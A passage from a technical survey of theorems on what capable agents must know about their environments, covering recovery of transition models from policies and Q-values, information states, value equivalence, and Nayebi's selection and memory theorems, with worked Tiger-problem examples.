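The theorem assumes that one failure rate holds for all goals up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can maintain such a rate if goals can be arbitrarily long. The proof covers agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. It takes a goal at which the agent does worse than the best possible and builds a longer goal by repeating it, with a return to the starting state each time. If the agent's chance of succeeding once is 99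 percent of the best possible, its chance of succeeding 69 times in a row is just under half of the best possible, and the ratio keeps falling towards zero as repetitions are added.

This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth, but it limits the accuracy their bound can guarantee. Suppose an agent loses one percent of its chance of success in every trial, so that 1 − δ = 0.99^N. For p = 0.5, the bound is tightest at about 100 trials, where it is 0.083, and becomes looser for longer goals.

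Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their either-or goals ask for exactly r occurrences of s′ in N trials or exactly r + 1. An optimal agent chooses r + 1 as long as p is greater than (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the possible switching points divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts. With p = 0.3 and ten trials, the agent first chooses the smaller number at r = 3, and the estimate is 3.5/11, or 0.318. For failure rates below one half, the error is at most

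1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ·p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With 50 trials and p = 0.5, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Failure rate | Lu and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.079 |

The bound of Lu and colleagues is far tighter for nearly perfect agents but weaker for agents that fail more often, because its second term does not shrink as goals get longer.

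Lu and colleagues' algorithm also takes the transition's true probability p as an input. It finds which values of p are consistent with the agent's choices, and certifies the transition if the true value is among them. An auditor with a simulator or trusted records can use the algorithm to find where an agent is reliable, but not to discover an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues leave certification from behaviour alone to future work. The algorithm also checks only the agent's first action for each goal, so an agent could pass by choosing well and then fail to carry out its choice.

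In a maze with 625 states, certification identified where the agents could be trusted. Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is competent will recover the wrong model. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination. The drone's behaviour would look excellent in a world where the highway really was the destination. Lu and colleagues prove that any model that makes a poor policy look good must differ from the true environment by at least a certain amount. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, their algorithm recovers that model,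 such as the drone's mistaken map, with the same error bound.

### What a single policy reveals

A policy for only one goal also carries some information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent sees which of n states it is in, chooses among m actions, and maximises a reward that depends only on the state. An observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal.

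An environment with n states and m actions has mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the transition probabilities of two actions in some states turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and environments with tied optimal policies have zero volume. Learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, or exactly n·log₂ m bits.

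For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, so the observer still knows very little about most of them. The 46-bit figure is the same for every reward function that distinguishes at least two states, whether the agent maximises total, discounted or average reward.

The result holds even for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem on short-sighted agents because the two results measure different things. Learning that one action beats another rules out half of the possible environments, but each individual probability could still have any value between 0 and 1.

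The calculation covers only optimal policies that use no memory and no randomness. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

### Recovering a model from Q-values

Many agents learn without estimating transition probabilities, often by learning *Q-values*. Q(s, a, g) is the total reward the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted. In June 2026, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues showed in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that Q-values for enough goals also determine the environment.

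The Bellman equation relates each Q-value to the possible next states:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

Here M(s′, g) is the immediate reward for arriving in s′ under goal g plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Ordinary learning uses experience of the environment to find Q, whereas Letcher and colleagues start from Q, the policy and the rewards, and solve for P.

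Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms, and for some goal one room has value 1 and the other 0.6. If the Q-value of the action is 0.9, the probability p of reaching the first room satisfies p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.9, so p is 0.75. If both rooms had the same value, the Q-value would be the same for every p. If their values were 1 and 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the Q-value would shift the estimate of p by 0.5. With three possible rooms, recovering the probabilities requires a Q-value for a second goal.

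In general, each goal provides one equation for the unknown transition probabilities, so recovering random transitions usually takes as many goals as there are states, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. If transitions are deterministic, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because only one next state is consistent with the Q-value. Letcher and colleagues also prove that a single reward function is not enough in general for random transitions, even with the Q-values of every policy and every discount rate.

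Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transition model and adjusts it until it agrees with the agent's Q-values. They tested it on agents that had learned without a transition model, including one that had learned to move the simulated Reacher arm's fingertip to four positions. That agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This may be because training had made the Q-values consistent from one real step to the next, and P-learning relies on that consistency.

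Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal at tasks the original agent had never practised, such as reaching given joint velocities. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

This method needs only simple goals, while Richens and colleagues need an agent that succeeds at long sequences of goals. However, the observer needs access to the agent's Q-values as well as its behaviour. The theory covers only agents that learn Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large environments.

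### Determining a model and using one

Richens and colleagues argue that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem supports this in the sense that anyone who obtains a general agent's policy also obtains enough information to reconstruct the environment. As they acknowledge, it does not establish that the agent represents the transition probabilities or plans with them.

For the transition with probability 0.3, a lookup table could list "many" for k up to 2 and "few" from 3 onwards. Anyone who has the table can work out that the probability is near 0.3, but an agent that follows it only looks up entries and never calculates with the probability. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the first choices for all ten-trial goals would take about 20,000 entries. Storing the 2,000 transition probabilities would take less space and let the agent work out what to do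 for any goal. An agent with limited memory therefore has a reason to keep a real model, although the theorem does not prove that it keeps one.

The Reacher agent is a less artificial case. It chooses the action with the highest Q-value and never uses the transition model that its Q-values determine. It could not pursue velocity goals itself, so Letcher and colleagues had to extract the model and train a new policy in it.

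An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly, in which case the algorithm of Richens and colleagues might miss the model even though a probe of the agent's activations would find it. Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by intervening on its activations, as Emneby and colleagues did with beliefs. Richens and colleagues warn of circular reasoning here, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to such interventions comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

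Recovering a model from real behaviour is harder still. The theorem on causal models assumes that the observer can query the agent without limit and learn its policy exactly. In September 2026, Levine posed a more realistic version as an open problem, in which each query returns a single action drawn at random from the agent's policy. The problem is to find how many queries determine the causal model to a given accuracy, and how that number grows with the agent's shortfall. Levine suggests starting with decision problems with only two variables. If the observer does not know the agent's goal either, no number of queries is enough without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model produce the same behaviour.

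## What a capable agent must know when the state is hidden (2026)

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that see the full state of their environment. It leaves open what an agent must know about variables it cannot see. A correct belief state is always enough (see the first section), but many agents can act optimally with much less.

### Summaries that are good enough

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an agent can compress its history without losing reward. They call a summary of the history an *information state* if it meets two conditions:

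- The summary and the next action determine the expected reward.
- The summary and the next action determine the probabilities of the next summary.

A planner can then treat the summaries as the states of an ordinary MDP, and the best policy for that MDP is also the best policy for the original problem.

The belief state meets both conditions. The lead from the first section, counted as sounds from the left minus sounds from the right since the last door opened, also meets them in the Tiger problem. Subramanian and colleagues give an example from factory maintenance. A machine wears out in stages, and the operator must pay for an inspection to see its current stage. The stage after the last inspection or repair, together with the time since then, is an information state. The operator can update it without knowing the wear rates, so a standard learning algorithm can find the best maintenance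 policy without estimating them first.

An information state does not have to predict the next observation. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on its position, and a television in its view changes by itself. The position is an information state, although it does not help predict the next picture on the screen.

An *approximate information state* meets the two conditions with some error. Its reward predictions are off by at most ε, and its predicted distribution of the next summary is within a distance δ of the true one. For an agent that discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, Subramanian and colleagues prove that the policy planned with such a summary falls short of the best policy by at most

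2 · (ε + γ·ρ·δ) / (1 − γ)

Here ρ measures how much the planner's value estimates vary across summaries. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and ε and δ are both 0.01. Total discounted reward is then at most 10, so ρ is at most 5, and the policy loses at most 1.1. With γ = 0.99, total discounted reward is at most 100, but the same errors give a bound of 101 on the loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. An agent that plans far ahead therefore needs a much more accurate summary.

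An agent can learn such a summary from data because it can measure both errors without a model of the hidden states. Subramanian and colleagues train a network to reduce a weighted sum of the squared errors. They do not determine which environments have a small information state.

### Models that are good enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked a related question about models in environments where the agent sees the state. Planners rely on the *Bellman update*. Given a policy and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update computes each state's expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of v at the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

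For example, suppose an action leads to one of three rooms with values 1, 0.6 and 0.2. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the average value is 0.68. A model with probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4 gives the same average, although it rules out the second room. A planner that uses only these values does just as well with the wrong model.

The set of equivalent models shrinks as the planner needs the model to match the environment on more policies and functions. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions from the previous section has 1,900 free transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model must match it on five policies, one for each action, and ten linearly independent functions, the set of equivalent models has at most 1,000 dimensions. With 20 such functions, only the true model remains.

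Grimm and colleagues recommend training models to match the updates a planner will use. They prove that the usual method, maximum likelihood, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. They also argue that value equivalence explains the success of earlier systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program. The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), adds that classical methods may spend effort on parts of the environment irrelevant to the task.

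### Goals that name hidden states

Two papers from 2026 study what a capable agent must know when the state is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions in Richens and colleagues' theorem that the agent sees the state and never acts at random.

Randomness matters because an agent could use it to avoid committing to an answer. In the "few or many" test from the previous section, an agent that flips a coin to choose its first action succeeds half the time on average. If the better option succeeds 60 percent of the time, the coin-flipper achieves 83 percent of the best possible result, and its choice gives the observer no information. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.5 could flip a coin for every goal, so Cifuentes requires δ to be below 0.5.

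With δ = 0.2, the agent can afford a coin flip only while the better option succeeds at most 62.5 percent of the time. Beyond that, it must choose the better option more than half the time. The observer finds the largest threshold k at which the agent chooses "many" at least half the time, and divides it by the number of trials N. The error in the estimate of the transition probability p is at most

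√(2p(1 − p)·L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With 50 trials and p = 0.5, this compares with the earlier bound as follows:

| Failure rate | Deterministic agent (Richens and colleagues) | Agent that may randomise (Cifuentes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.112 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.132 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.178 |

Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds if the agent sees only observations. In the original proof, the best policy walks to state s, takes action a, checks whether it landed in s′ and repeats. An agent that cannot see the state may never know whether it is in s. But the goals have no deadline and every state can be reached from every other, so an agent that acts at random will, with probability one, take action a in state s as many times as the goal requires. Each time, it lands in s′ with probability p. No policy, even one that sees the state, can do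 better than acting at random.

The chances of success for "few" and "many" are therefore unchanged. Only the agent's first action can be better or worse than chance, and to choose it well the agent must in effect know which side of the threshold p falls on.

Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive. It holds even in an environment where every state looks the same, so an agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it did. The result holds there because the goals name hidden states. If they named only observations, an optimal agent in that environment would not need to know any transition probabilities, since nothing it did would change what it saw. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover from an agent that is good only at goals about observations. The theorem may fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly, because a random walk would then no longer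 be optimal.

An agent may not be able to learn from its own observations how to meet goals that name hidden states. Shaw and colleagues' two POMDPs, described in the section on explicit models, produce the same observations under every sequence of actions. But floating from state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.1 in one and 0.526 in the other. A bet that this happens at most twice in ten trials succeeds 93 percent of the time in the first environment and 4 percent in the second. An agent that learned only from its own observations could not know whether to bet for or against this. It would have to learn about the hidden states in some other way, for instance from a trainer who tells it whether it met each goal. Cifuentes's theorem applies to an agent that has this knowledge, and does not imply that experience alone can provide it.

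Cifuentes also simplified the goals for deterministic agents. Written out in full, a choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in 50 trials is a list of about 10¹⁵ sequences of outcomes joined by "or". Cifuentes needs only two sequences, r successes in a row or N failures in a row. The best chances of completing them are pʳ and (1 − p)ᴺ, so an observer can infer from each choice which is larger. With p = 0.3 and N = 10, an optimal agent prefers two successes to ten failures (0.09 against 0.028) but prefers ten failures to three successes (0.028 against 0.027). Together, these choices place p between 0.245 and 0.302. The error shrinks in proportion to log N/N instead of 1/√N, although for p = 0.5 the proven bound is tighter than the original only from about 700 trials.

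### Betting on observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) examines what an agent must know to predict its observations, without using hidden states. Nayebi calls the results *selection theorems*, a term from John Wentworth's 2021 proposal for a research programme, *Selection Theorems*. Such a theorem shows what an agent's performance implies about its internal structure.

The tasks are bets on tests, in the sense of the section on predictive states. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event, which is a set of possible observation sequences. A bet proceeds in three steps:

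1. After some history, the agent reports "yes" or "no" to say whether it expects the event. Nayebi calls this output the *report bit*. It has no effect on the environment.
2. The environment carries out the fixed actions.
3. The agent succeeds if its report was correct.

Let p be the probability of the event given the history, and let m be the distance between p and one half. The best report succeeds with probability ½ + m, and the other one with probability ½ − m. If the agent gives the worse report with probability w, its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

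w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about events that are clearly likely or unlikely. In the Tiger problem, an agent that has heard one sound from the left will next hear "left" with probability 0.745, so m is 0.245 and the fraction is 0.66. If the agent reports "no" one time in ten, its regret on this bet is 0.066.

Nayebi assumes only that the regret is low on average over some collection of histories and tests, so the agent may do badly on a few. Suppose the average regret is 0.05, and m is at least 0.25 for half the bets. On those bets, the agent gives the worse report at most 15 percent of the time. The collection has to include both clearly likely and clearly unlikely events. Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same report, just as the regulator in the previous section does well by always keeping the cellar door shut.

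### From bets to probabilities

Even a perfect record on these bets may not reveal the probabilities. Nayebi constructs a device that first shows a neutral symbol, then shows either 0 forever, with probability r above one half, or 1 forever. For every test, the best report is "yes" if the event includes a run of 0s and "no" otherwise. An optimal agent therefore gives the same reports whether r is 0.6 or 0.9.

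Nayebi's remedy is to offer the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. An optimal agent chooses the test when p is above λ and the lottery when p is below it. The observer offers K lotteries, with chances spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and takes the share of offers in which the agent chooses the test as an estimate of p. If the agent sometimes chooses at random, the observer averages its probabilities of choosing the test. The mean squared error is at most

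2 · (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, the bound is 0.0025, so the typical error is at most 0.05. If p = 0.745, the agent prefers the test to the seven lotteries from 0.05 to 0.65 but not to those at 0.75 and above, so the estimate is 0.7. With a single lottery, the bound is 0.25, and the observer learns only whether p is above one half. Regret quickly becomes the main source of error. An average regret of 0.01 raises the bound for ten lotteries to 0.0225, and adding more lotteries cannot bring it below 0.02.

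The observer can also recover a full predictive model if a linear predictive state representation describes the environment. To do this, the observer offers lotteries for the core tests and their extensions, each of which puts one more action and observation before a core test. The observer does this after as many histories as there are core tests, and the predictive states of those histories must be linearly independent.

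For listening in the Tiger problem, the core tests are "listen and hear left" and "listen and hear right". Two suitable histories are the start, before any sound, and the moment after one sound from the left. The true probabilities of the core tests form the table

S = [0.5, 0.745; 0.5, 0.255]

with one column per history. The probabilities of hearing "left" and then passing each core test are

Y = [0.3725, 0.6175; 0.1275, 0.1275]

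The update matrix for hearing "left" is Y times the inverse of S:

B = [0.8725, −0.1275; 0.1275, 0.1275]

Its eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, the reliabilities of listening in the two hidden states, as in the section on identifiability.

With ten lotteries and an optimal agent, an observer would get the rounded estimates [0.5, 0.7; 0.5, 0.3] and [0.4, 0.6; 0.1, 0.1]. These give B = [0.9, −0.1; 0.1, 0.1], with eigenvalues of about 0.89 and 0.11, so the observer recovers the sensor's approximate reliability from the agent's choices alone. Nayebi's guarantee for the matrices requires the errors to be small compared with the smallest singular value of S, so here it starts at 15 lotteries.

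This method requires an observer who can put the agent into chosen histories, and Nayebi expects it to suit restricted tasks that can be reset. The lottery method for single tests makes no assumption about the environment's dynamics, and Nayebi suggests that it could be applied to the most advanced AI agents in real-world settings.

### What memory must keep apart

An agent's memory *merges* two histories if both leave it in the same state. The agent then behaves the same way after both, apart from chance. Nayebi's memory theorem quantifies how much an agent loses by merging histories that call for opposite bets.

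Suppose one agent in the Tiger problem has heard left, left, right, and another has heard only right. Their latest observations are the same, but their beliefs that the tiger is on the left are 0.85 and 0.15. The next sound will be "left" with probability 0.745 after the first history and 0.255 after the second. An agent that merges them reports "left" with the same probability x after both. Its success rates are

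0.745x + 0.255(1 − x) after left, left, right

0.255x + 0.745(1 − x) after right

These average to 0.5 for every x, while an agent that distinguishes the histories succeeds with probability 0.745. The merging agent's average regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.745, or about 0.33.

In general, an observer draws pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and draws a test for each pair. Let Q be the probability of drawing a merged pair and a test whose event has probability at least ½ + g after one history and at most ½ − g after the other. The agent's average regret is then at least

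Q · 2g / (1 + 2g)

In the Tiger example, g is 0.245. If the observer always draws this pair and this test, Q is 1 and the bound equals the regret, 0.33. If the observer draws them one time in ten, the bound is 0.033.

The agent can merge histories that lead to equal beliefs without any loss. For instance, left, left, right and left, right, left, left, right both put the left ahead by one sound. The loss from forgetting also depends on how often the agent merges histories that lead to different beliefs. An agent that remembers only its last ten sounds cannot distinguish a history that began with two sounds from the left from one that began with two from the right, if five sounds from each side followed. Its success rate at predicting the next sound is then 40 percent below the best possible, but ten sounds split evenly between the sides less than 1 percent of the time.

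The memory theorem concerns which histories an agent's memory distinguishes, not how the memory represents them. A belief, a lead and a complete transcript all distinguish the necessary histories. The theorem therefore holds trivially for an agent that stores the whole transcript, but the agent's low regret still shows that it can extract the right report from that transcript.

### What the tasks build in

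The three theorems make different assumptions about the agent and its goals:

| | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The state | Observations | Observations |
| Random choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Required performance | A failure rate below 1 on every goal | A failure rate below 0.5 on every goal | Low average regret on a chosen set of bets |
| What the goals are about | States | Hidden states | Future observations |
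| What an observer recovers | Transition probabilities | Transition probabilities of the hidden states | Test probabilities, and a predictive model under further conditions |

The tasks in all three theorems are open to the objection that they assume the conclusion. Choosing between a test and a lottery amounts to judging whether the test's probability is above λ, so an agent that answers correctly for every λ can hardly lack the probability. Nayebi's theorem also limits the error in the recovered probability when some of the answers are wrong. The "few or many" goals are also questions about a probability, though less directly.

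Nayebi accepts that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations its tasks never test, and presents the results as relative to the tasks. This matches the theorem of Grimm and colleagues, in which a planner can use many different models if it needs few policies and functions, but only the true model if it needs all of them. How much either result implies about an ordinary agent depends on how many situations its tasks require it to distinguish.

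The Tiger problem requires the agent to distinguish some histories, but not many. Under the best policy, the agent opens a door as soon as one side has a lead of two, meaning two more sounds than the other, so it never reaches the history "left, left, right". It does have to distinguish "right" from "left, right", because if the next sound is from the right, it should open the left-hand door after the first history and listen again after the second. A memory with three values, for leads of −1, 0 and 1, is enough. The agent must therefore remember something about the past, but not the probability of any sound, which it would need to choose between bets on sounds and lotteries.

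The objection therefore applies less to the memory theorem than to the recovery theorem. The memory theorem requires only two histories after which the best choices are opposite, and many ordinary tasks contain such pairs.

For agents that see the state, Nayebi also proves a version of the theorem of Richens and colleagues that assumes low average regret instead of a limit on the failure rate for every goal. Under this weaker assumption, longer goals cannot make up for high regret, so with an average regret of 0.05, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.05.

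Even exact transition probabilities do not always determine *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with the example of a lamp that is lit half the time, whether or not the agent presses a button. In one possible mechanism, a hidden coin decides whether the lamp is lit, and the button does nothing. In another, pressing the button reverses the coin's result. If the agent did not press and the lamp is lit, it would also have been lit after a press under the first mechanism, but not under the second.

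### Modules, regimes and shared representations

Nayebi derives three corollaries from the memory theorem, each for a particular kind of task collection.

The corollary on *informational modularity* assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks and that each block contains pairs of histories with opposite best bets. If the agent's average regret is low, its memory rarely merges such pairs in any block, though the guarantee is weaker for rare blocks. With an average regret of 0.01 and the Tiger margin of 0.245, the probability of drawing a merged pair and a test that separates it is at most 0.06 in a block that makes up half of the tests, and at most 0.30 in one that makes up a tenth. The corollary does not imply that the agent has separate modules, because a single undivided memory can keep all the necessary distinctions.

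In the corollary on regimes, a regime is a hidden condition, such as a season or a shortage, that determines which tests are likely to come up. Nayebi assumes that two histories call for clearly opposite bets on the same test only if they belong to different regimes. An agent with low average regret must then remember which regime it is in whenever the regime reverses the best bet. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about subjective experience. The comparison is loose, because the corollary applies to any hidden condition that reverses a bet. In the Tiger problem, the regime could be the side on which the agent has heard the tiger more often.

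The last corollary gives conditions under which two agents must have the same memory, up to a relabelling of its states. For each history, Nayebi lists the tests whose events are clearly likely, clearly unlikely or neither, where "clearly" means by a margin of at least g. The corollary makes three assumptions:

- The average regret of both agents, on the same histories and tests, tends to zero.
- Neither memory distinguishes histories that have the same list.
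- Whenever two histories have different lists, the collection includes a test that is clearly likely after one and clearly unlikely after the other.

The third assumption fails in the Tiger problem for g = 0.2 if the collection pairs the history "left, right" with "left, left, right". The next sound is "left" with probability 0.5 after the first history, which is neither likely nor unlikely, and 0.745 after the second, which is clearly likely, so the lists differ. But the beliefs, 0.5 and 0.85, are too close for any test to be clearly likely after one history and clearly unlikely after the other.

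The second assumption is also strong, since an agent can have low regret and still remember more than it needs. Nayebi connects the corollary to evidence that neural networks develop representations similar to each other's and to those in brains as their tasks become more general. Shared tasks could explain part of that similarity, but the corollary guarantees a match only between agents that remember nothing beyond what the tests require.
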